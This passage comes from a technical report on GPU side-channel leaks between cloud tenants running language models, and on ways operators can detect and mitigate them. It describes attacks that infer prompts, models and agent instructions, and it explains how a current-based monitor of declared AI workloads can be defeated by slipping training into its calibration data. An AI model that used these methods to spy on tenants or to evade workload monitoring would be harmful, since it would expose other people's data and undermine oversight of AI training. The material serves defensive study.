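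NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider the Grace Hopper leaks a security issue, because they were coarse-grained and because untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers object that their attacks don't need a shared NVLink connection, and they are right, since the leaks come from shared counters and a shared driver. NVIDIA's description of the leaks as coarse-grained fits the published results, which are mostly program names and approximate token counts.

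The cloud companies also didn't treat placement as a flaw in their products. Google classed Zhao and colleagues' August 2023 report as an abuse risk and passed it to its Trust & Safety team. Microsoft told Shao and colleagues that it already had defences against side channels, so the Azure result wasn't a vulnerability. Shao and colleagues reply that those defences don't address how the scheduler places customers. By contrast, several companies that shared prompt caches changed their services or documentation after researchers contacted them.

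### How much priority the risk deserves

The main argument for giving these attacks low priority is that an observer learns little from them. Contention usually reveals which model is running, when it is busy and roughly how much text it generates, and each inference requires several conditions to hold at once. A company that rents whole GPUs and keeps its models in GPU memory avoids most of the channels. Stealing a password would probably be an easier way for an attacker to get the text of the company's prompts.

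These attacks are a concern because the conditions for them could become easier to meet. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, write that cloud vendors remain sceptical about side-channel attacks because of noise and the difficulty of sharing a server with the victim. Their own attack on Cloud Run overcame both. Dedicated hardware is also expensive enough that many customers will keep sharing servers. Shao and colleagues estimate that a service with 30 million requests a year would cost about $17 a month on AWS's serverless platform and at least $323 on a dedicated server.

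These attacks could also go unnoticed, because the observer measures only their own work and some probes, such as Song and colleagues' memory reads, don't noticeably slow the victim. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that nobody uses these methods.

How much priority to give these attacks depends on what a customer needs to hide. Someone running a public chatbot on a well-known model loses little if a neighbour learns the model's name. The risk is greater for a company whose choice of model or activity pattern is confidential, such as one preparing an unannounced product on a shared GPU.

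## What operators can detect by watching contention

An operator can see contention more clearly than a tenant can because it knows which tenants share each machine, can read hardware counters that tenants usually can't, and can compare one program's speed across many machines. Engineers first used this information to find noisy neighbours, but it can also help operators spot tenants who probe others.

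### Finding the cause of a slowdown

Operators usually describe latency with percentiles. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish. *CPI2* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013) reports a complaint from a team at Google that, for more than an hour, one in 66 user requests took over 200 milliseconds instead of 40. That is about 1.5% of requests, so the 99th percentile would have risen above 200 milliseconds while the median and the 95th percentile looked normal.

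A high latency percentile could come from a long queue, a slow network or a neighbour. To help tell these apart, Google's engineers measured cycles per instruction (CPI), the number of clock cycles a processor spends on each instruction it completes. A processor waiting for memory uses cycles without completing instructions, so CPI rises when a neighbour fills the shared cache. In one web-search job, CPI and request latency had a correlation of 0.97 over a day. The correlation was poor for servers that spent most of their time waiting for other servers.

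The CPI2 system works as follows:

1. On each machine, it counts cycles and instructions for every task during 10 seconds of each minute.
2. It combines the readings from all the tasks in a job and calculates their mean and standard deviation for each type of CPU.
3. It flags a task whose CPI is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and looks for a culprit after three flags in five minutes.
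4. It compares the slow task's CPI over about 10 minutes with the CPU use of each other task on the machine.
5. If a suspect's score reaches 0.35, it can limit the suspect's CPU use for five minutes.

To calculate the score in step 4, let c be the victim's CPI in a given minute, t the level at which CPI2 flags it, and u the share of the suspect's total CPU use that fell in that minute. The minute adds u(1 − t/c) to the score if c is above t, and u(c/t − 1), a negative number, if c is below t.

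Suppose t is 2, and the victim's CPI is 4 for two minutes and 1.5 for the other eight. A suspect that did 80% of its work in the two slow minutes scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35, which is just high enough to trigger action. A task that worked steadily throughout scores 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.1.

In May 2011, CPI2 flagged a task on a machine with 57 tenants. The top suspect, a video-processing job, scored 0.46, and four others scored between 0.39 and 0.44. The video job was the only one of the five that users weren't waiting for. An administrator stopped it, and the flagged task recovered.

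Limiting a suspect also tests whether the system chose correctly. In about 400 such trials, the victim's CPI clearly improved in roughly 70% of those involving production jobs. The monitoring used less than 0.1% of CPU time. Zhang and colleagues note that the method would do worse against several tasks that each cause a little interference, such as tasks that take turns filling the cache.

### Applying the method to a model server

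CPI2 covers only CPUs, but an operator could apply the same reasoning to a GPU that serves a language model. The baseline needs more care because a model server's speed changes with its own batch, but the server can use the batch's contents to predict how long each step should take.

With the rough figures from the step-time example, 20 users with 1,000 tokens each should produce steps of about 18 milliseconds. If steps take 25 milliseconds while no prompt is in prefill, the server's own work doesn't explain the extra 7 milliseconds. Another program on the GPU or a power limit that has slowed the chip could be responsible.

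Wang and colleagues found that inter-token latency closely follows KV-cache use. This suggests that an operator could predict latency from cache use, although the operator might still miss a small unexplained delay.

An operator also has fewer tenants to suspect on a GPU than on the CPU machines Google monitored, since a vGPU machine on an A10 has at most five neighbours. But it is harder to see what each one is doing. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NVIDIA profiling interface used in the study can count events only for kernels in the same program session as the profiler. An operator can't simply attach the profiler to a tenant's program from outside, and may have to rely on coarser data, such as when each tenant was using the GPU.

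### What a probing tenant looks like

The timing probes described earlier are small and repetitive. Fu et al. and Song et al. each used a single GPU thread, although the chip can run thousands at once, and their probes produced little except a list of timings. A model server, by contrast, launches many different kernels and sends text back to users.

Fu and colleagues' probe would be the easier of the two to notice because it took GPU turns that the victim could otherwise have used, which tripled the median response time to about 7.5 seconds. An operator with a reliable baseline would easily notice the slowdown, but if the operator had recorded the baseline while the probe was already running, 7.5 seconds would look normal. Google's approach reduces this risk because it builds each job's baseline from tasks on many machines, and a probe is unlikely to affect most of them.

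An operator who looked only for slowed workloads would miss Song and colleagues' probe, which did not measurably slow its victim. The probe waits for one read to return before it starts the next. On their workstation, each read took about 872 nanoseconds, which works out to roughly 1.1 million reads per second. If each read fetched 128 bytes, the probe would use about 0.15 GB per second of memory bandwidth, or 2% of the 8 GB per second that a partly offloaded model used on the same machine.

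An operator could instead search for the probe's own pattern, but some legitimate programs behave the same way. For example, a health check may launch the same tiny kernel at regular intervals to confirm that the GPU is responding. An attacker could also run a real model alongside the probe to look more like an ordinary tenant.

Probes against shared serving software are ordinary prompts, so GPU measurements are unlikely to distinguish them from other traffic. Instead, the operator can look for one account that sends many prompts with the same opening and different continuations, the pattern that Mirage uses to detect guessing.

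### Detectors designed for GPUs

*GPUGuard* (2019) proposes a detector for kernels that run at the same time on one GPU, possibly on the same compute unit. It uses a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests. In the paper's evaluation, the detector caught every case of contention and had a false-positive rate of 8.5%.

When GPUGuard detects contention, it places the programs involved in different security domains but lets them keep using the parts of the GPU that are safe to share, according to *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, a UC Riverside dissertation. This slowed programs by 8% to 23% during an attack and did not slow them when the detector found nothing.

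Some false alarms are tolerable because the response is mild. If the detector wrongly separated programs 8.5% of the time, and each separation caused as much slowdown as it does during an attack, the average slowdown would be between 0.7% and 2%. GPUGuard responds to contention that could carry a signal, whether or not the program is spying.

Almusaddar and colleagues built ShadowScope to check whether a tenant's own program is running as it should. It records a trusted run of each kernel with the GPU's performance counters, then compares later runs with that recording. On a V100, which has 80 compute units, reading four counters on each unit gives 320 values per sample.

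Traces from a GPU are hard to line up because scheduling and other programs stretch them. ShadowScope therefore runs a short marker function before and after each kernel. The function performs an unusual type of memory operation that shows up in one of the counters, marking where each kernel begins and ends. ShadowScope then correlates each segment with the trusted recording. A correlation of 0.8 or less is a mismatch, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm.

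The researchers tested four kinds of attack, with 100 normal and 100 attack recordings for each program:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Attacks detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Redirects a kernel to the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| "Mind control" | Makes a neural network skip some of its layers | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | Reads memory rapidly to corrupt nearby data | 100% | 4% |
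| Slowdown | Forces the memory chips to pause for maintenance | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels gave worse results than these averages. For a sorting program, ShadowScope wrongly flagged 25% of normal runs because the counters supplied fewer than 20 readings per kernel.

All four attacks change either what the victim's program does or how the GPU's memory behaves, and none is a passive timing probe. A passive probe leaves the victim running the same instructions in the same order, so the counters would probably change very little.

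Other tenants' normal work can also make a trace look less like the trusted one. In a separate test, the researchers compared traces of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.982 when AlexNet ran alone, 0.953 when it ran with other copies of itself, and 0.897 when it ran with a simple vector-addition program. They warn that the lower figure could lead to more false alarms, and other programs are usually present on a shared GPU.

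To avoid the limits of NVIDIA's counters, Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version with extra hardware that checks kernels inside the GPU. It slowed programs by an average of 4.6%, from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for a small neural network. They measured this in a simulator modelled on the GTX 480, a much older GPU, so the slowdown on a current data-centre GPU could differ.

### Recognising the kind of work a tenant runs

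The signals that identify a noisy neighbour can also indicate what kind of work it is running. Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes a batch of data, calculates how to reduce its errors and updates its weights. Inference alternates between prefill and decode, with no weight updates. Cryptocurrency mining would probably look different from both, because a miner repeats one calculation at a steady load for hours and moves little data.

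Tenants can make some of these distinctions from contention alone. In a master's-level project on GPU side channels, Motta (2026) used latency traces to sort 30 models into five categories, with an F1 score above 0.90 on all three consumer GPUs tested, as long as the classifier was retrained for each one. Individual models were harder to identify, with scores from 0.63 for models with similar structures to 0.96 for distinctive ones.

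An operator can also measure electricity use without access to the tenant's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around a power cable of an NVIDIA H200. The aim was to let an inspector check that a GPU's owner ran only the work they had declared, for example under an international agreement that restricts training. A cloud operator could use the same method on a tenant who rents a whole GPU.

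Earlier studies mostly trained classifiers on labelled examples of training and inference. Kimpson cites two from 2026, one that reached 97% accuracy using supply current and another that reached 98% using the GPU's own telemetry. Both did much worse against some methods of disguising training that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. In the telemetry study, detection fell to 43% for one such method.

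Kimpson's detector learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. The 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings cover periods when the GPU was idle, running a small language model, training it or doing unrelated calculations. The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each window to 25 numbers that describe the rhythm of the current but not its strength. It then fitted an isolation forest, which gives high scores to data that random splits can easily separate from the rest.

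The threshold was the level that 95% of windows in a second recording of declared work stayed below. During continuous monitoring, an alarm started when three of five consecutive windows exceeded it.

On the test day, the researcher hid short periods of training, from 5.1 seconds to four minutes long, between periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188 training periods that the test scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the test was favourable to the monitor. It used only one GPU and one model of 168 million parameters, nobody adapted the disguises to the detector, and it left out the disguise that had worked best against earlier classifiers.

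The declared work was also narrow. A cloud tenant might run many models under changing loads, and the detector needs a recording of each kind of work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of both recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which is at least an obvious failure.

Someone who secretly trained a model while an inspector was recording declared work to set the monitor's threshold could stop the monitor from detecting later training. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 28 minutes of declared work used to set the threshold. This raised the threshold enough that the monitor missed every window of one run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the failure could go unnoticed.

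The inspector wouldn't find the problem here by openly running some training as a test, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of training that ran alone. Kimpson recommends testing with work that resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden work might.

Unlike Google's system, the sensor measures the current of the whole card, so if several tenants share the GPU, it can show that undeclared work is running but not which tenant is running it.

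### False alarms across a cluster

A rate that looks low on one GPU can overwhelm the staff of a large cluster. One false alarm in 8.8 hours, repeated across 1,000 GPUs, would produce

1,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 2,700 false alarms per day.

If one tenant was hiding something that day, the operator would have to find that tenant's alarm among about 2,700 others that were false or repeats.

Even this estimate is uncertain. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the monitor covered only 0.475 hours of text generation, during which it raised no alarms. If alarms occur independently, T hours without one show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. For 0.475 hours, that limit is 6.3 alarms per hour, or about 150,000 a day across 1,000 GPUs.

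To show that a 1,000-GPU cluster would have less than one false alarm a day, the operator would need about 72,000 GPU-hours without an alarm, which the cluster would accumulate in three days. Making sure that no tenant was hiding work during those days would be harder than collecting the data.

False alarms matter less when the response is automatic and does little harm. CPI2 identified 0.37 suspects per machine per day, or a few thousand a day in one large cluster, according to Zhang and colleagues. Wilkes (2014), in *Control issues in warehouse-scale datacenters*, put the total number of interference incidents at tens of thousands a day. Google could handle many of these by limiting a batch job for five minutes, but no operator could investigate that many possible spies by hand.

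### The privacy cost of detailed monitoring

Detailed monitoring gives the operator, and anyone who gains access to the operator's records, the information that an observing tenant tries to infer. For example, Gu and colleagues identified a model and the exact length of its outputs from the timing of its kernel launches. A log of every launch would contain that timing without noise, for all tenants. Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge that the performance counters they rely on have the same problem.

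Finding noisy neighbours requires much less detail than using contention as a side channel. For each task, CPI2 recorded the job name, CPU type, time, CPU use and cycles per instruction once a minute. Each reading was an average over 10 seconds, whereas the models that Gu and colleagues tested finished a response within three. Such an average would combine several responses, but it could also hide a probe that caused little contention.

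An operator who needs finer measurements doesn't have to store them. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings per second, which at two bytes each is roughly 35 GB per GPU per day. The detector reduces each five-second window of about a million readings to 25 numbers, so the operator could keep those and delete the readings. A thief could then learn less from the records, but the 25 numbers would still reveal what kind of work a tenant was doing, because they are adapted from a set that researchers chose for separating training from inference.

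### What an alarm can prove

Google's engineers called the tasks that slowed others "antagonists", but noted that the interference might be accidental. In one case, a web service's CPI kept jumping between about 3 and 10, and CPI2 found no suspect with a score above 0.07. The engineers traced the jumps to the service itself, whose CPI normally rose when it had little work to do.

Kimpson makes a similar point about the supply-current monitor. An alarm shows that the GPU ran something unlike the declared work. The cause might be training, a harmless calculation or a mistake in the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no trained model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation but doesn't by itself show that anyone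 broke the rules.

Intent is even harder to establish for timing probes. Many tenants time their own work to check that they are getting the speed they pay for. A spy can collect the same measurements and analyse them later on a different computer, where the operator can't see the analysis.

An operator would therefore need other evidence, such as an account's behaviour before the probing began. Zhao and colleagues had to spread copies of their program over hundreds of servers to reach a victim. A tenant who only runs a tiny kernel for days is much less suspicious than one who first spreads copies this way and keeps only the copy that shares a server with one particular customer.

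## Separating tenants and hiding the signal

An operator can make spying less useful without proving that a tenant is doing it. If the tenants get separate hardware, the victim's work no longer slows anything the observer can time. If the tenants must share hardware, the victim or the operator can hide the signal by making the victim's work look the same whatever the secret is.

### What each kind of separation costs

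Each kind of separation protects only the parts it covers, and most leave some equipment idle.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves | Cost in utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-share vGPU scheduling | Differences in the length of a neighbour's turn | Traces in the L2 cache and TLB; contention for PCIe | Turns that a machine doesn't need go to waste |
| MIG | Turn lengths, eviction from the L2 cache, queues inside compute units | Memory barriers, a shared driver, PCIe and power; the last-level TLB on Ampere | Seven of the smallest instances leave 15% of an H100's compute units unused |
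| Whole GPU | Contention on the chip | PCIe switches and host memory; NVLink if other tenants can use it | The GPU sits idle between requests |
| Separate memory controllers | Contention for host memory | PCIe switches and NVLink | Only as many distrusting groups as there are controllers |
| Whole server | Contention inside the server | The network and remote storage | Unused GPUs, CPUs and memory |

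Suppose four virtual machines have equal shares of a GPU and only one has work to do. Under the default best-effort policy, that machine can use nearly the whole GPU. Under fixed-share scheduling it gets a quarter, so its work takes about four times as long while the rest of the GPU sits idle. In return, the neighbours' turns no longer vary with how busy they are. Each neighbour still leaves traces in the TLB during its turn, so fixed shares would not stop the attack that Jin and colleagues built on those traces.

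MIG wastes less, but an operator can undo part of the benefit by running several virtual machines inside one instance. NVIDIA describes this arrangement for its RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell card, which splits into two 16 GB instances. An operator can attach a 4 GB virtual machine to an instance that also holds machines of other sizes, and they then share the instance's cache and compute units. Fu and colleagues' results show why this sharing matters. They inferred an agent's instructions with a probe inside the agent's own MIG instance, but a timing process in a neighbouring instance detected no activity.

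In pass-through mode, the host assigns an entire physical GPU to one tenant's virtual machine, as NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* explains. NVIDIA calls this "highly inefficient" for mixed or lightweight workloads. The inefficiency may be large, since by Alibaba's figures it would need 5.6 times as many GPUs to serve the same models without its Aegaeon sharing system.

Tenants that each have a whole GPU still share host memory. In the two-CPU server test described earlier, placing tenants on different memory controllers almost eliminated the resulting slowdown. The observer's reads took 845 nanoseconds while the victim was idle. An active victim added 336 nanoseconds, or about 40%, on the same controller and 0.3 nanoseconds on the other. Song and colleagues took 40 pairs of readings under each condition, and the two sets did not overlap. An earlier run on a rented server gave similar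 results, although they had not confirmed which GPU was which. The AUC was 0.955 on the same controller and 0.551 across controllers, and the second figure was not significantly different from chance.

This placement is hard to apply widely because a server with two CPUs can keep only two groups of tenants apart. If eight tenants each rent one of eight GPUs, each still shares a controller with three others. The operator also has to consider tenants who rent no GPU, because Song and colleagues found that a program on the CPU could detect a GPU's traffic through host memory with an AUC of 0.93.

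They did not measure how controller placement affects performance. A tenant whose data ends up behind the more distant controller would reach that data more slowly. The operator also has to know the server's layout and be able to tie each tenant to a controller.

Renting a whole server removes these remaining channels, but a tenant who needs only one of its eight GPUs leaves the other seven unused. The server's network traffic may still compete with other tenants' traffic, which matters if prefill and decode run on different machines.

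### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing runs the tenant's programs in a confidential virtual machine to protect data even from the cloud operator. The CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the host's software can't obtain.

NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation but published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on an H100. In outline:

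1. The GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware before running it.
2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive encryption keys.
3. The GPU signs a report on its identity and state, which the tenant checks.
4. The virtual machine encrypts its data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. The GPU copies the data from there over PCIe and decrypts it.

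The check in step 3 is called attestation. Each GPU has a private signing key from the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a verification service compares the GPU's report and measurements of the CPU's protected environment with known good values. The tenant releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after this check succeeds. The check typically happens once, at start-up, and confirms which hardware and software are present. It can't show what a neighbour might later learn from the program's timing.

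The GPU has to hold data in plaintext to compute on it. On the H100, the data sits in memory inside the same package as the chip, and the hardware blocks the host from reading it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses memory chips outside the package, so it also encrypts the traffic to them (NVIDIA, 2025).

Encryption changes the values a program stores or sends, but not how much it sends or when, so it does not hide timing. If a model writes 1 GB of KV cache to host memory, the encrypted copy is also about 1 GB and occupies the memory controller for about as long. One program can also push another's data out of a shared cache without being able to read it.

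In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues reconstructed language model prompts from memory access patterns on Intel's TDX, which provides confidential virtual machines on the CPU. Before a language model runs, the CPU splits the prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in memory, so the addresses it reads depend on the words. Acting as a malicious host, the researchers couldn't read the protected memory, but they could track which parts of it the program used. From a single recording, they reconstructed prompts with an average similarity score of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

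This attack relies on the host's control over the virtual machine's memory, so an ordinary tenant couldn't repeat it. Protecting the GPU would not have prevented the leak, which came from the CPU. The researchers' remedy was to rewrite the token lookup so that its memory reads don't depend on the text, and they considered the slowdown acceptable.

Vendors promise little protection against such attacks. Intel says TDX does not cover side channels from shared hardware, such as caches, and leaves them to software developers. Hornetz and colleagues write that vendors typically do the same. NVIDIA goes further and lists cache side channels as mitigated, and its GPUs turn off all performance counters in confidential mode. But its claim about cache side channels rests on the partitioned L2 cache, which the memory-barrier leak crossed.

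Gu, Valdez and colleagues also point to a possible timing channel in calls between the CPU and GPU, and recommend constant-time execution or added noise. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists leakage during token-by-token generation among six open problems for confidential AI agents.

NVIDIA reports inference at up to 98% of normal speed, which is a best case. Programs slow down more if they launch many short kernels or move a lot of data between CPU and GPU. The main alternative, computing directly on encrypted data, is 100 to 10,000 times slower, according to Forough and colleagues.

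### Whether MIG supports confidential computing

NVIDIA designed Hopper's version of MIG so that each instance could be its own protected environment, which would let several confidential tenants share a GPU. There is little sign that NVIDIA has shipped this feature. When Gu and colleagues studied memory barriers, NVIDIA had released drivers for confidential computing on one GPU (February 2024) and on several GPUs (February 2025), but none that combined it with MIG.

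NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list only two arrangements, in which a confidential virtual machine gets either one whole GPU or all eight Hopper GPUs in a server. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one person asked why MIG stopped working once confidential computing was on, and another replied that the combination "is not currently supported". In a second thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that NVIDIA's newer white paper no longer showed several confidential tenants on one GPU. Nobody in that thread had made this kind of sharing work.

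NVIDIA's newer designs also assign whole GPUs. Its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture runs protected containers under Kubernetes, software that places containers on servers. The *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 list whole-GPU pass-through for the H100 and H200, and those for version 1.1.0 add it for the HGX B300.

A tenant who turns on confidential computing in one of these supported modes therefore gets a whole GPU. Having the GPU to itself, rather than encryption, closes the on-chip channels. The tenant may still share a server, since NVIDIA began supporting several confidential virtual machines per server in the August 2025 release.

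The staging buffer may weaken the host-memory channel by accident. When Song and colleagues had a victim send unencrypted data through such a buffer, the observer's AUC was 0.41, whereas direct transfers to fixed host memory leaked clearly. They did not test a confidential virtual machine, so this is only a reason to expect less leakage there.

NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal to its confidential computing services on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of advanced AI models run sensitive work on servers owned by cloud providers or other companies, with no other tenants on the machine, while protecting the model and the data.

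### Making the work look the same

When tenants must keep sharing, the victim can hide a secret by doing the same visible work whatever the secret is. Song and colleagues tested this with footprint padding. Their probe could detect whether a victim was writing to a small or a large area of host memory, so with padding the victim always writes to a large one.

The padding was tested against two attackers. One used the original method and could reverse its rule if that worked better. The other retrained its detector on data collected while the padding was running, which is the more realistic test because a real attacker would adapt.

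| Padding | Original attacker's AUC | Retrained attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 64 MiB | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Control with two identical workloads | 0.55 | 0.49 |

With 256 MiB of padding, neither attacker did better than it did on two identical workloads. The test had only about 33 trials per condition, so the 95% confidence interval for the retrained attacker ran from 0.35 to 0.56, and a small leak could remain. Too little padding can leave a leak. The attackers could still tell a 64 MiB area from a larger one, although the delay had seemed to level off at about 24 MiB in an earlier test.

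The defence requires the victim to keep writing across 256 MiB of memory, which uses bandwidth that could serve requests. Song and colleagues did not measure the effect on throughput, latency or energy, and do not claim that the overhead is low.

Padding the footprint also does not hide the victim's write speed, which still affects the delay once the footprint is large. The attacks on output length and refusals relied on how long the writing lasted, so to block them the victim would also have to keep writing at a steady rate between requests. A model that was busy 20% of the time would then write about five times as much data as it needed to.

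A lower-overhead option is to use larger pages, which reduces the number of address translations. Covering 256 MiB takes 65,536 pages of 4 KB but only 128 pages of 2 MB. Song and colleagues saw no change when they switched to larger pages, but they couldn't confirm that the IOMMU was actually using them, so their test doesn't show whether larger pages help. Turning the IOMMU off removed the signal, but it also lifts the limits on which memory each device can reach, so it isn't a sensible defence on a shared server.

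Fu and colleagues tested padding for mixture-of-experts models, where the number of experts that run in each layer had revealed an agent's instructions. For gpt-oss-120b, they divided each request into 144 slots, four for each of the model's 36 layers, and filled every slot with the same amount of activity. They replayed the model's recorded routing on a programmable chip and tried to identify the instruction from the chip's power use.

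| Schedule | Accuracy from one request | Accuracy from five requests averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural routing | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Same total activity, spread evenly | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Every slot filled to a constant level | 50.8% | 52.8% |

Spreading the activity evenly and filling every slot both brought the attack's accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Spreading it evenly would be hard with a real model, though, because each layer needs the results of the one before it and its work can't be moved to another layer. Filling every slot kept the chip active for about 108% more cycles and raised estimated energy use by about 69%, although the replay took no longer. A busy GPU has few idle slots to fill, so on a real server the extra work would probably slow other requests.

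They also removed the secret from the shared computation. The model always proposed an action, instead of being told whether to ask for approval, and a separate trusted program then applied the approval rule. The model received the same request and produced the same tokens under both rules, so its timing no longer depended on the rule. The observer's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.5%, counting failures to decide as errors, and was 47.37% among the cases it did decide. The trusted program still made the prescribed decision in all 48 test cases.

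When the model doesn't need the secret, this seems a better defence than padding because it adds no wasted work to the GPU. But it is difficult to apply to an agent that can use any tool. The researchers gave the trusted program correct labels for each action and for whether the user had authorised it, which a real program would have to work out for itself. Fu and colleagues mention an agent that could contact only approved websites, but an attacker still got it to upload private files to the attacker's own account on one of those sites.

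The memory-barrier leak between MIG instances depends on how often the victim launches kernels, so Gu and colleagues suggest merging the victim's code into fewer, longer kernels. They did not test this, and they expect it to take a lot of engineering because many programs rely on closed-source NVIDIA libraries that use short kernels.

Merging kernels might also hide which model is running but not how long its output is. If a server ran each decode step as one kernel, the launch pattern that distinguishes one model from another would mostly disappear, but an observer might still be able to count the launches, one per token. To hide the count as well, the server would have to produce several tokens per kernel, which would make new requests wait longer to join the batch.

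Confidential computing gives developers another reason to try this, because it adds overhead to each kernel launch. NVIDIA advises doing more work per launch, and the SGLang server can now replay a recorded sequence of kernels during prefill. SGLang's developers made this change for speed, and it would weaken the side channel only if a replayed sequence also triggers fewer memory barriers.

### Why random noise protects less

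Adding random delays sounds like an easier way to hide a signal than making the work constant, but an observer can average noise away. Suppose two secrets make the observer's average reading differ by Δ, and random noise spreads single readings around their average with a standard deviation of σ. If the noise in each reading is independent, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of only

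σ / √n.

An observer who picks whichever secret is closer to that average then guesses wrong with probability

Φ(−Δ√n / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, assuming that the noise is roughly normal and the two secrets are equally likely.

For example, let Δ be 6 nanoseconds, the delay that a language model caused on Song and colleagues' workstation, and let σ be 60 nanoseconds. The table shows what happens if the defender adds enough noise to double σ.

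| Readings averaged | Wrong guesses, σ = 60 ns | Wrong guesses, σ = 120 ns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 49% |
| 100 | 31% | 40% |
| 1,600 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 6,400 | Below 0.01% | 2.3% |

If the defender doubles the noise, the observer needs four times as many readings for the same accuracy. Song and colleagues' probe took about 340 readings per second under heavy contention, so going from 1,600 readings to 6,400 would lengthen collection from about 5 seconds to about 19. The defender bears the overhead of adding noise all the time.

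If the victim's work is constant, Δ is 0 and the observer guesses wrong half the time for any n. In Fu and colleagues' power measurements, averaging five requests raised accuracy from 76.9% to 87.5% with natural routing, but only from 50.8% to 52.8% when the researchers had filled every slot.

Noise hides a secret better when the observer can collect only a few readings, for example if the secret concerns one request that lasts a second. Noise that drifts slowly is also harder to average out, because neighbouring readings share the same error. But an operator can't count on either condition, since an agent may process similar requests all day under the same instructions.

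Gu and colleagues propose adding noise to defend against their attack. A victim with two MIG instances could run the model in one and issue memory barriers at random from the other, but would have to pay for the second instance. The victim could instead issue the barriers from the model's own program, but barriers slow memory operations much more in the instance that issues them than in others. The noise might offer limited protection, since even two busy neighbours only halved the covert channel's capacity in the earlier noise test.

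NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues, who tested only Hopper and Ampere GPUs, that MIG on its newer Blackwell GPUs lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of their attack. That should help, but an observer can compensate by taking more readings. If the ratio falls to a third, the observer needs nine times as many, which is a serious obstacle to counting tokens but a smaller one to recognising a model that runs all day.

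### Limits on timers and performance counters

Operators can also restrict an observer's measurement tools. Performance counters are the easiest to restrict, and NVIDIA's existing limits on them block attacks such as *Leaky DNN*. However, these limits also prevent tenants in confidential mode from profiling their own programs. NVIDIA provides a developer mode for profiling, but a GPU in this mode fails attestation.

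These limits don't stop a probe that times its own work. Song and colleagues ran their host-memory attack as an unprivileged user with the counters disabled, and Fu and colleagues didn't use the counters either.

Restricting timers is harder because ordinary programs need them. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed the standard functions for measuring the time between two GPU events as unsupported in confidential mode, though it might enable them later. Fu and colleagues' probe relied on timing of this kind. But FlashInfer, a library that times candidate kernels to choose the fastest for each task, needed a replacement, and according to NVIDIA it now reads the GPU's global timer in confidential mode. Song and colleagues' probe used that same timer. Confidential mode also doesn't restrict an observer when only the victim has turned it on.

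Making the clock less precise would not help much either. If a tenant's clock advances only once per microsecond, the tenant can't detect a 6-nanosecond delay in one read, but can time 1,000 reads in a row. The delays then add up to 6 microseconds, which the clock can measure.

Some attacks work without a clock. Zhang and colleagues checked which value was left in memory, Nazaraliyev and colleagues counted the reads they could make before a page moved, and PromptPeek used the order in which replies arrived.

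Monitoring software can also leak information between tenants. Fu and colleagues built a covert channel between two MIG instances of an A100 by having one program alternate between heavy arithmetic and idling in half-second slots. A different user in the other instance read the card's total power use through NVIDIA's standard monitoring interface. All 25,920 bits arrived correctly, at about 2 bits per second. The sender was cooperating, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary model reveals anything this way. An operator can close this route by letting tenants see only figures for their own instance, which would barely affect anyone who doesn't need power readings for the whole card.

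### Matching the protection to the secret

Published guidance mostly sorts GPU sharing by the kind of work and how far the tenants trust each other, as in the NVIDIA and AWS advice on Kubernetes time slicing described earlier. NVIDIA presents MIG as the choice for several developers who need predictable speed on one server. NVIDIA designed its Confidential Containers architecture for organisations in regulated industries that process sensitive data or run valuable models on equipment they don't trust, according to its *Release Notes*.

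An operator can combine this guidance with the measured leaks to choose an arrangement for each kind of secret.

| What the tenant needs to hide | Reasonable arrangement | What a neighbour or host might still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because one team owns all the programs | Time slicing or MPS | Much of what the programs are doing, but only within the team |
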